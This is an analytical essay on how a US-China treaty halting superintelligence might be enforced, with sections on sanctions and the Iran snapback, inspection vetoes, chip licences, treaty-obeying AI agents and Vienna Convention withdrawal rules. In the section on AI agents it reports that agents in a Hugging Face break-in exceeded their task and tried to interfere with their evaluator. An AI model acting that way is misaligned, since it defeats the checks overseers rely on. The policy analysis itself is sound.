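"Sanctions" has no exact legal meaning and can refer to ordinary unfriendly acts, countermeasures or measures ordered by the Security Council. In 2007 Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that about a third of 204 uses of economic sanctions had been at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined an earlier edition of their study and accepted only five of its forty claimed successes, because many of the others involved force or ended without the target giving way. Both counts leave out some of the best results, in which a state gave in to the threat of sanctions and they were never imposed.

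Sanctions on either the United States or China would also hurt the countries imposing them. In response, China could again restrict exports of rare earths, and the United States could cut banks off from the dollar. Other governments would have to accept those losses to punish a violation they might know about only from one side's intelligence.

Security Council measures are stronger in law because they bind every UN member. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council first decides that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order economic measures or, if those are inadequate, authorize force. These decisions need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes under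 Chapter VII, so China or the United States could veto measures against itself.

### How sanctions on Iran came back without a vote

The Security Council once designed a penalty that no veto could block. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. According to the United Nations, the resolution's "snapback" provision meant that if a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote.

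France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, according to Mishra (2025). Russia and China then sought a six-month delay but lost that vote too. The European governments considered the sanctions back in force before the end of the month. The sanctions included bans on uranium enrichment as well as economic measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

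Russia and China refuse to recognise this. According to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council, they argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use the snapback by not keeping their side of the deal and by reimposing national sanctions. They also say that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The Europeans reply that they acted before that date, so only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, predicted "two parallel realities" (The National, 2025).

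The objection about standing has some merit, since a state that breaks a bargain has a weak claim to its benefits. But accepting it would let almost any violator defeat a snapback by pointing to some failure on the other side. No court has settled the question. Iran was still contesting the sanctions in December 2026. In a letter to the UN, it wrote that resolution 2231 and all its mechanisms no longer had legal effect, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

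The dispute has made the restored sanctions much harder to apply. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee that oversees them did not meet between September 2025 and June 2026. It received thirteen requests for exemptions from asset freezes, and each time Russia and China appear to have written that they did not consider themselves bound. They also blocked the appointment of the committee's experts. According to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026), by August 2026 the dispute had kept the Council from agreeing on leaders for its committees for eight months, the longest such delay in its history.

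In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran. The vote was eleven to two, with two abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The British government says the sanctions still bind every UN member, but concedes in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* that the panel will no longer operate. The United States now wants to set up a monitoring body outside the UN, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Eleven countries set up a similar body for North Korea in 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions there.

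The snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China carry out those sanctions. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, said that Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. Penalties can also make a violator harder to monitor. Iran responded to the snapback by moving to suspend its cooperation agreement with the IAEA, and by July 2026 the agency could no longer fully monitor the nuclear programme. Military attacks on Iran, including the war that began in February 2026, probably also contributed to this.

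An AI treaty could still use the same idea. It would work best with benefits that each side controls directly, such as chip licences that expire unless both governments renew them. Then the penalty would not depend on a reluctant third country.

### Who can order an inspection?

The MIRI draft has a procedure for accusations, mostly in Articles X and XI. A government with a concern notifies the accused government, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection of the suspected site.

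The host government must then give inspectors access within 24 hours of the Council's order. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Even if the Council decided immediately, the process could take six days. That is quick by diplomatic standards, but long enough for 100,000 H100s to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the draft's limit on a training run.

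The Council might never order a challenge inspection, because the United States and China must both consent, so either can block an inspection of itself. The inspected government must also approve the inspectors. If the Council does find a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, but only by consensus.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention has the opposite voting rule. Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The accused can limit what inspectors see to protect some secrets, but it cannot refuse the inspection.

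Yet states went at least 25 years without using this rule to request a challenge inspection under the convention. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence, finding nothing or provoking an inspection in return. The right to request one may still have deterred some violations, but that is hard to measure.

Copying the chemical weapons rule exactly would not help a council of two, because the accuser and the accused would both have to step aside, leaving no one to vote. It would be simpler to give each government a yearly quota of inspections it could order alone. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side carry out up to eighteen inspections a year without a joint body's approval. The MIRI draft already limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in each country, which would limit harassment under such a system. However, New START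 covered declared military bases, and a government would be more reluctant to let a rival choose any building in the country.

Elsewhere in the draft, a veto favours caution, because either country's inspectors can stop a monitored training run from starting by withholding approval. The technical body can also have chips powered off when it cannot tell what they are doing, although a Council member could veto that decision.

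Article XII lets a party with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence act on its own, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or force. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. Combined with the inspection veto, this means that China could stop the United States from inspecting a suspicious data centre but not from deciding to sabotage it. An agreement should make checking easier than attacking, and giving each side a right to some inspections would probably improve the draft more than adding any penalty.

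Scher and colleagues favor the consensus rule because they expect great powers to join only an agreement that reflects their power. Each country's own verifiers would also receive all the technical body's information. This may be a realistic view of what the two governments would sign, but the arrangement leaves the central disputes to national intelligence. A state that acts on mistaken intelligence takes a legal risk.

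In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), who once led the FATF's risk group, proposes that governments settle more of this in advance. They would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. When these appeared, specified development steps would slow or stop before anyone reached the dangerous capability. The aim is to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is in each side's interest. Governments would argue less over how to respond, but they could still dispute whether a warning sign had appeared.

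### Enforcement built into chips

Some penalties could take effect through hardware, without a vote. The MIRI draft mentions technology that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely when it could not verify compliance. As written, however, the draft would let the United States or China veto the shutdown of its own chips.

An expiring licence for chips would avoid the veto. Each chip would contain a secure component that checks for a digitally signed licence, and the chip would stop or slow down when the licence expired. If renewal needed signatures from both governments, either could stop or slow the other's chips by not signing. This is a small-scale snapback, because the licence ends unless both governments agree to extend it.

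The licence would have to expire very quickly, because a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's training limit within hours. Engineers could instead limit the number of operations each licence allows. At that site, a budget of 10¹⁹ operations per chip would add up to 10²⁴. But answering ordinary questions would use up the budget just as quickly, so a busy data centre would need new licences several times a day.

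Both countries would then depend on each other to keep hospitals, banks and perhaps armies running. Either could threaten a shutdown in a dispute unrelated to AI, and a hacker who stole the signing keys could cause one by accident or for ransom. Each government would also have a strong reason to stockpile unlocked chips, which the treaty's inspectors would be looking for.

The technology is not ready either. Scher and colleagues warn that current remote methods probably have security flaws that chip owners could exploit, and that owners could decline to install new firmware. The researchers would keep inspectors on site or the chips switched off until better methods existed. Old chips without a secure component would need to be modified or closely guarded.

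A shut-off also has a legal advantage over sabotage, because governments can reverse it once the violator complies. If both governments agreed to the shut-off in the treaty, it would not need to qualify as a countermeasure. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, told Shapira that the United States should prepare enforcement tools before a crisis creates the political will for a deal. That seems right for hardware in particular, since nobody could redesign and replace the world's AI chips in the weeks after a disaster.

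### AI agents that obey treaties

A more speculative option is to enforce treaties through AI systems themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that generally carry out their users' instructions but refuse to do anything that would violate a chosen treaty. A military or economic planning agent, for example, would read the treaty and judge whether an order was consistent with it. If states could verify that each other's agents worked this way, they might not need to monitor officials' orders as intrusively.

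The agents would need a way to interpret the treaty. The article considers two options. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation, or the treaty could include special rules and set up an arbitration body. The article also argues that international law should treat such an agent's actions as acts of the state that deploys it, so that a government could not blame its software for a violation.

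This could become more useful as AI takes over more AI research. If a secret project depended on thousands of AI agents and they all refused to help, the state would have to find human researchers instead. But the proposal focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves out those of private companies, which build most frontier AI. A cheating government could also show inspectors agents that obey the treaty and use others for the forbidden work.

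Reliability is another problem. According to Wagman, the agents in the Hugging Face break-in went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Developers cannot yet promise that an agent will comply with a treaty if they cannot reliably keep it within the rules of a test. The proposal therefore seems better suited to supporting an agreement that states can already verify than to replacing inspections.

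### Could an international court reach companies?

Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* suggests reaching companies more directly by learning from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Pearce worries that a company could break the rules in one country and sell the resulting AI in another. National regulators can inspect work on their own territory but cannot easily review what a company does elsewhere.

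Pearce would borrow the ICC's principle of complementarity, under which the court acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely. An AI body could likewise leave most cases to national regulators and step in when they failed. Pearce also points to ICC members' detailed duties to cooperate, because an illegal AI project might have its data centres, staff and owners in different countries.

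Pearce concedes that the ICC tries people, not corporations, that building forbidden AI may seem far less heinous than the crimes it now tries, and that bringing AI development under such a court is politically improbable. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues mention the related idea of treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. Prosecuting researchers would avoid the problem of corporate defendants, but prosecutors would have to prove what the researchers intended.

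The larger obstacle is that neither the United States nor China belongs to the ICC, and ICC members have sometimes failed to arrest people under its warrants. The court could still inspire a rule that countries in an AI treaty would refuse to let a company sell a model in their markets if an international body found that the company had built it illegally. This would resemble the EU's power to withdraw a model from its market, and it would not require arresting executives in California or Beijing. It would do little to stop a government project whose model was never meant for sale.

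### Do treaties change what states do?

Scholars have long disagreed about how much enforcement treaties need. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their treaties because they negotiated them in their own interests, because reconsidering every promise takes a lot of time and effort, and because they feel obliged to. The Chayeses attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of capacity or the time governments need to adjust. They recommended reporting, clarification and technical help, and considered harsh sanctions expensive and rarely useful.

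George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but thought this was often because treaties required little beyond what governments would have done anyway. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it made states depart from what they would otherwise have done, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger punishment because states gain more by cheating on them.

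Both arguments apply to AI, but to different violations. A company might exceed a training limit without its government's knowledge, or two governments might count operations differently. The MIRI draft's 36-hour reply and five-day explanation suit such cases, and immediate sanctions would probably make them worse. But a secret national project to build superintelligence would be deliberate. The draft's ban would also be extremely deep, because it would stop work that companies and governments are spending enormous sums on. Downs and colleagues therefore have the better argument about the violation that matters most.

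The broadest evidence on treaties' effects comes from Steven Hoffman and colleagues' 2022 review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically combined the results of 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature within governments' control that seemed likely to improve results in those fields. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* concludes from this that treaties without such mechanisms are of doubtful value.

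The review also found that successful treaties worked mainly through socialization and shared norms, and less through long-term legal processes. Governments may therefore change their behaviour because they come to see a rule as normal, which gives the Chayeses some support. The two findings are compatible if a credible penalty helps establish the norm.

"Enforcement" is a broad category here. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a 2016 plan by Hoffman's group for a review of this kind, grouped legal penalties and fines with "naming and shaming". A finding that enforcement mechanisms help therefore doesn't show that economic sanctions do. Governments also choose which treaties have enforcement mechanisms. They may add them mostly to treaties they already intend to comply with, which would make the mechanisms look more effective than they are.

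The results are an even less certain guide to arms control. Countries have made few major arms treaties, and researchers can rarely tell how many weapons states would have built without them. Most of the studies also measure average effects. That is a reasonable way to judge a human rights treaty, which would be a success if it reduced torture in half its member countries, but an AGI treaty might fail completely even if it stopped every country but one.

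Trade and finance also have advantages that AI lacks. A tariff that breaks the rules does limited harm, the injured country can retaliate with a similar tariff, and both expect to be trading for decades. These are close to the conditions under which repeated dealings make cooperation rational. Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen designed an earlier framework for treaties whose aims are not mainly economic, and the study of the WHO's recruitment code applied it. The framework requires incentives that match states' own interests, institutions that can encourage compliance or penalise violations, and well-resourced supporters who push for action. The MIRI draft provides for such institutions, but as long as an accused superpower can veto an inspection of itself, they would be most effective against the countries least able to build superintelligence.

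## When does the law let a state leave or suspend a treaty?

A state can lawfully leave a treaty if the treaty allows it or if all the other parties agree. Otherwise it needs one of the grounds in the Vienna Convention, mainly a serious breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances. A plea of necessity may excuse a state that breaks a treaty in an emergency, but it doesn't end the treaty. Governments can drop a political commitment without meeting any of these conditions.

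Suppose the United States, China and most other countries belong to a treaty like the MIRI draft. American intelligence notices a warehouse in western China that uses far more electricity than it should. Analysts think there is a 60% chance that it holds several hundred undeclared AI chips and is using them to train a model the treaty forbids. China says the building is a cold store and vetoes an inspection. The United States wants to resume its own training before it falls behind. The law would be the same if the two countries' roles were reversed.

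The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) is the best guide to how a court would treat the American case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned much of its share of the work in 1989, fearing damage to wildlife and to Budapest's drinking water, and in May 1992 it gave notice that it was ending the treaty. The Court rejected all five of Hungary's grounds for doing so. It also held that the Vienna Convention's rules on breach and changed circumstances reflect customary law in many respects, so they would largely bind the United States even though it never joined the Convention.

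### Leaving under the treaty's own terms

Arms control treaties often contain a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party withdraw, after giving notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the party makes that decision itself, Washington would not have to prove that the warehouse held any chips. A 60% suspicion, held in good faith, would probably be enough.

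The United States would still have to obey the training limits during the notice period, which would be three months under a clause like the NPT's and twelve under the MIRI draft. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it would also have to leave the whole treaty unless the treaty or the other parties allowed otherwise. Without that permission, it couldn't drop the training limits and keep its right to inspect Chinese data centres, so it would lose its inspectors when it most wanted them.

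Under Article 68, a state can revoke its notice before it takes effect, so notice can serve as a warning. China would have up to a year to open the warehouse, and if it did, the United States could stay in the treaty without negotiating a new one.

If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a state leave only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The dam treaty had no exit clause, and the Court found no implied right to leave because the two countries had set up a lasting scheme of joint investment. A court might well read a treaty to halt superintelligence for decades the same way. The parties could still end that treaty if they all agreed. In the example, China might gladly agree if it wanted to race openly, but every other party would have to agree too.

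### When the rival breaks the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention gives states rights after a material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. A forbidden training run would clearly qualify, but updating the register of chips a week late probably would not.

If only the United States and China belonged to the treaty, the United States could respond to a material breach by ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. If the treaty had more parties, ending it would require the agreement of every party except the violator, and one party acting alone could only suspend it.

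A party "specially affected" by another's breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. This works for promises that a state can keep to one country and not another, such as landing rights for airlines. It doesn't work for a limit on AI training, because if the United States responded to a Chinese breach by training a large model, it would also break its promise to Japan.

Article 60(2)(c) suits arms control better. It applies if a breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to its remaining obligations. Any other party can then suspend the treaty between itself and all the others. A secret attempt at superintelligence would almost certainly meet this test, because each party accepted limits on the understanding that the others would too.

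Under Article 72, however, a state that suspends a treaty must not do anything that tends to obstruct its resumption. A country that has suspended landing rights can restore them the next day. Training a model far above the limit would be harder to reverse. The United States could delete the model afterwards, but its researchers would remember how they had built it, and China would have to trust that no copy survived. If the United States used the suspension to try to win the race, it would arguably be breaking Article 72. It would have a stronger legal case if it suspended something it could easily restore, such as Chinese inspectors' access to American sites.

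More seriously, all of these rights depend on an actual breach. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building works that would let it divert the Danube without Hungary's help. Hungary gave notice in May 1992, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river in October. The Court held that Hungary's notice was premature because building the works was lawful and only diverting the water violated the treaty. By the same reasoning, if an AI treaty banned only training, a rival could lawfully fill a warehouse with chips, hire the researchers and prepare the data, and nobody could invoke a breach until the training run began.

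The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem because it also bans preparations such as keeping large groups of chips at undeclared sites, even if they are unused. A few hundred undeclared chips would probably be a material breach too, because the whole draft depends on knowing where the chips are.

The United States would still need to show that the chips were there. The Vienna Convention sets no standard of proof, and probably no court would have jurisdiction, so in practice the United States would have to persuade other governments. If it suspended the treaty and the building turned out to contain no chips, the United States would have committed the first breach, and China could invoke Article 60 against it.

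A state's own compliance also affects its right to leave. The Court held that Hungary had weakened its right to end the treaty by breaking it first, and would have done so even if Czechoslovakia had already committed a material breach. The treaty also remained in force even though both countries had broken it. Similarly, the United States would have a weak claim if it had let its own companies exceed the limits, and the treaty would remain in force even if both sides had cheated for a long time.

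The violation must also be of the AI treaty itself. If China stole an American company's model in breach of some other rule of international law, the United States might be able to take countermeasures, but it could not end the AI treaty for that reason.

### Notice and objections

Article 65 requires a state that relies on breach or changed circumstances to notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why. The state must then wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of "special urgency". If nobody objects, it can go ahead. If any party objects, as China surely would here, the parties must seek a solution through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means.

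Article 66 lets either side request non-binding conciliation if the two sides have found no solution twelve months after the objection. China has opted out of this article by a reservation, and the United States is not a party to the Convention, so the article probably wouldn't apply between them. But the Court said that the procedure in Articles 65 to 67 generally reflects customary law, at least in requiring states to consult in good faith. It also noted that Hungary had given only six days' notice.

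"Special urgency" would be the obvious argument for acting sooner, but the Convention doesn't define it. It only shortens the time for objections, and a state still can't ignore an objection once another party has made one. Article 65(5) is more useful to a government in a hurry, because a state that has stopped performing without giving notice can still raise its legal ground later, when another party accuses it of a violation. This doesn't make the earlier conduct lawful if the ground turns out to be bad.

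Under Article 45, a state loses the right to rely on a breach if it knows the facts and then behaves as though it accepts that the treaty continues. American officials could lose that right if they watched the warehouse quietly for a year to protect an informant. They should probably protest as soon as they are sure of the breach, even if they don't reveal everything they know.

### Could AI progress count as an unforeseen change?

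Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent. The change must also radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. A state can't rely on a change that results from its own breach.

Hungary argued that communism had collapsed, the dams had become less profitable, and environmental knowledge and law had advanced. The Court held that politics and economics were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose, and that the fall in profitability did not transform what each side had to do. It also did not consider the environmental advances "completely unforeseen". The treaty contained articles that let the parties take account of them.

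The same objection would apply more strongly to an AI treaty, since governments would sign it because they expected rapid progress. Scher and colleagues call the rate of progress "volatile and uncertain". Their draft lets officials change the definition of restricted research "in response to changing conditions", and they want the definition to cover approaches unlike present AI, such as brain-inspired systems, if those start to look dangerous. A government that had signed such a text could hardly claim that a breakthrough took it by surprise, and this claim becomes weaker as treaties get better at adapting to new technology.

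Algorithmic progress might transform the obligations themselves if governments eventually had to monitor home computers to enforce a cap on training. The cap would stay the same however much algorithms improved, but this monitoring would be a far heavier duty than the one states accepted. Scher and colleagues already foresee this problem, which weakens a plea that the change was unforeseen. A state might do better to argue that the parties foresaw the trend but not its speed, though the Court's reasoning offers little support for that argument.

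The plea would also fit the warehouse case poorly, because a rival's cheating is a breach, and Article 60 has its own rules for breaches. The United States could argue instead that the treaty rested on a rough balance of power in AI, which had since disappeared. This argument is stronger than Hungary's because the balance of power is much closer to the purpose of an arms treaty than socialism was to the purpose of a dam. But the United States would have to show that the balance had shifted, which would be hard because it doesn't know what is in the warehouse.

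### Can a state that joined the race plead necessity?

Necessity is a plea under the law of state responsibility, which governs when a state must answer for a wrong. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles allows the plea only if breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation excludes it or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

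The Court held that necessity never ends a treaty, even when the plea succeeds. The treaty may lie dormant during the emergency, but the duty to comply revives as soon as the emergency is over. Hungary accepted that it would have owed compensation even if its plea of necessity had succeeded.

The Court readily agreed that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, and national survival obviously is one. Hungary had scientific studies predicting serious harm, but the Court held that fear of a possible peril was not enough. A distant danger can count as imminent only if it is already certain and inevitable. A committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had weakened its case by asking for at least five years of monitoring before anyone made a reliable forecast.

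The American case has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous AI. They also report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they consider this ample reason for a treaty. A 10% chance is very high by the standards of public safety, but it is far from "certain and inevitable". The Commission's commentary sets a slightly lower standard. It accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril, which suspicious electricity use would not do.

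The requirement that there be no other way is just as strict. The Court pointed out that Hungary could have protected Budapest's water by purifying river water or by putting gravel back into the river, and it did not matter that purification would clearly have cost more. The United States would have to explain why publishing its evidence, demanding access, imposing sanctions and taking countermeasures would all fail. It would also have to explain how a second forbidden model would protect anyone from the first, when the second might itself threaten an essential interest of the whole international community.

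So necessity is a very poor excuse for rejoining the arms race. It might excuse a smaller breach, such as disclosing confidential inspection records to warn other governments, or cutting off a remote computing service that the treaty obliged the United States to provide. Smaller breaches are easier to connect to a specific danger and to stop when it has passed.

A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. American and Chinese companies built most of the world's frontier AI, with their governments' encouragement. If that counts as contributing, neither country could plead necessity about AI, and the excuse would be open mainly to countries that had stayed out of the race. The Commission's commentary suggests a narrower test, under which the contribution must be substantial and not incidental. On that view, the emergency is the secret project, and the United States would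 not have caused it if it had kept the treaty since signing it.

The Court took a fairly broad view of Hungary's contribution. Hungary had signed the treaty knowing what was then known about the river, asked in 1983 to slow the work, asked in 1989 to speed it up, and then suspended it three months later. The Court concluded that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary had helped to bring it about. A cautious lawyer would therefore expect a tribunal to look at what Washington had done about the particular danger. The plea would probably fail if Washington had licensed the chips in the warehouse for sale to China, or had spent years resisting stronger inspections.

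### A right to leave without the chips

Article XV of the MIRI draft adds conditions to an ordinary supreme-interests clause. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It has unlimited duration and lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those twelve months, the departing state must help the treaty's technical body certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over all its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After the withdrawal, other parties may still take "protective actions" against it under Article XII if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

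A state that withdraws from an ordinary arms treaty gets back the freedom it gave up by joining. The draft also lets states withdraw, but they would get back very little, which removes most of the practical reasons to leave. A state that left could stop attending meetings, admitting inspectors and paying for the technical body, but it would have fewer chips than if it had stayed.

This is sensible because withdrawal would otherwise be a lawful way to cheat. The draft lets a country keep using AI chips as long as inspectors can check them, much as the NPT gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology under inspection. North Korea left the NPT and kept what it had built. Article XV would bar a country from accumulating chips as a member in good standing, then giving notice and starting training.

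The departing state's continuing duties also seem valid in law. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases parties from a treaty that has ended "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and a state that signed Article XV would have agreed to keep those duties after leaving. The treaty could not impose such duties on a country that had never joined, because that country would not have agreed to them. Whether any treaty could authorise the use of force against a former party is a separate question under the UN Charter.

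Article XV, however, is close to useless as an answer to the warehouse. The United States would give notice because it feared that China was racing, spend a year dismantling its own data centres, and leave with no means of catching up. A government that wanted to race would do better to cheat in secret. If it wanted to respond to another state's cheating, it would do better to suspend the treaty under Article 60, which doesn't require it to surrender anything. The draft's own provisions on violations might limit that right, because under Article 60(4) a treaty's own terms on breach take precedence. The drafters should state expressly whether the right to suspend still applies, since it may be the only exit that a law-abiding great power could use.

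It is also hard to imagine either great power obeying Article XV. If the United States gave notice but kept its chips, it would violate the treaty, and the other parties would have the same bad options as after any other violation by a superpower. The clause would work much better against a medium-sized country whose chips came from abroad. The clause might matter to the Senate, which would be asked to approve a treaty that the United States could leave only by giving up its chips or violating the treaty.

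Still, a weak right to leave makes the promise stronger. If both countries mainly need reassurance that the other will hold back, each benefits if the other cannot leave. Article XV is probably reasonable for a government convinced that superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it. A government that thought the danger only plausible would want a right to leave that left it no worse off than its rival.

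### Twelve months at the speed of AI

Traditional notice periods rest on the assumption that little will happen while they run. METR reported in November 2026 that the "time horizons" of leading AI systems were doubling about every 3.6 months. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 10 over twelve months (2^(12/3.6)) and about 1.8 over 90 days.

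The table compares this with the older trend in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a doubling time of around seven months from 2019 to 2025.

| Wait | Where it comes from | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Objections under Article 65; notice under the NPT | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | Notice under the MIRI draft or Article 56 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
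| Up to 15 months | Objections, then the wait for conciliation under Article 66 | 18 times | 4.4 times |

At the faster rate, a rival whose systems could do a day's work when the United States gave notice would have systems that could do two weeks' work when the notice expired a year later. The United States would have obeyed the limits during that year, so a notice period favours whichever side is already cheating. Even three months could be too long, because about 325 H100s can exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in 90 days.

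These figures are only a rough guide. METR calls the confidence intervals on its January estimates "very wide". It had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks, and it found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI improved far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. More importantly, the trend comes from large companies working in the open with enormous numbers of chips. A hidden project with a few hundred chips would be unlikely to keep up unless it could copy methods from elsewhere.

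But other evidence also suggests that a year now covers more progress than it used to. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A negotiator who thought a twelve-month period was about right in 2025 would now need about six months to cover the same progress, or four to nine months given that range.

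Shortening the notice period would also let a state that wanted to race leave sooner. If states could leave after 90 days with all their chips, the others would have only 90 days to prepare. It would be better to give withdrawal and suspension different timetables. A state might have to wait a full year to leave, but be able to suspend specified obligations within days if another party refused an inspection. It would have to resume them once the inspectors got in. Washington could then respond to the locked warehouse lawfully and fairly quickly, without first proving what was inside, and China could end the suspension by letting inspectors in.

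### Chip bans and older trade treaties

Instead of leaving the AI treaty, the United States might respond by cutting China off from more chips and imposing wider sanctions. Those measures could violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds both countries as members of the WTO. Article I of the GATT generally requires a member to give all other members the best treatment it gives any country. Article XI generally forbids bans and quotas on exports.

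China has already made this complaint about existing American chip controls, requesting consultations at the WTO in December 2022. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists claims under the GATT and under agreements on investment, services and intellectual property. China has since expanded the complaint, most recently in January 2025. It had not gone to a panel of judges when Jaffe (2026) reviewed it in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. Jaffe calls the strength of China's case a "close call", partly because no panel has ruled on whether export controls of this kind violate the GATT.

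The main American defence would be the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. These include trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and a "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States has long argued that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies, but panels have disagreed. The first ruling, in 2019, concerned Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that a government acting in good faith has wide freedom to decide what its security requires, but that the panel itself must decide whether an emergency exists. It found that there was an emergency and ruled for Russia. In 2020 another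 panel accepted that there was an emergency between Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the country's refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating Qatari television.

The United States then lost a series of cases in 2022 over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The panels found no emergency in either situation. The panel on Hong Kong wrote that an emergency must be of "the utmost gravity" and amount to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations.

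Kim (2025) reads these decisions as confining the exception to war or a complete severance of diplomatic, trade and political relations. American chip controls would almost certainly fail that test, since the two presidents met in November 2026 and plan to meet again. But this reading seems too narrow. The Hong Kong panel said that a near-breakdown would be enough, and the provision on supplying a military doesn't mention emergencies. Jaffe considers that provision the better American defence because the Chinese military has reportedly obtained restricted Nvidia chips, but no panel has yet decided how far it extends. Czechoslovakia raised this problem in 1949, when it objected to American export controls on the ground that "practically everything" could contribute to a country's war potential.

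The two governments also disagree about what the controls are for. China says that the United States is using security as a pretext to preserve its technological lead, and that American controls cover 2,800 items while international arrangements cover about 1,800. American officials who talk about winning the AI race make the first accusation easier to believe. An AI treaty would help with both complaints, because a ban on sending chips to undeclared sites would come from a list that many countries had agreed on and would apply to American companies too. If the United States had good evidence of a secret superintelligence project, it could also make a reasonable case that relations were near breakdown.

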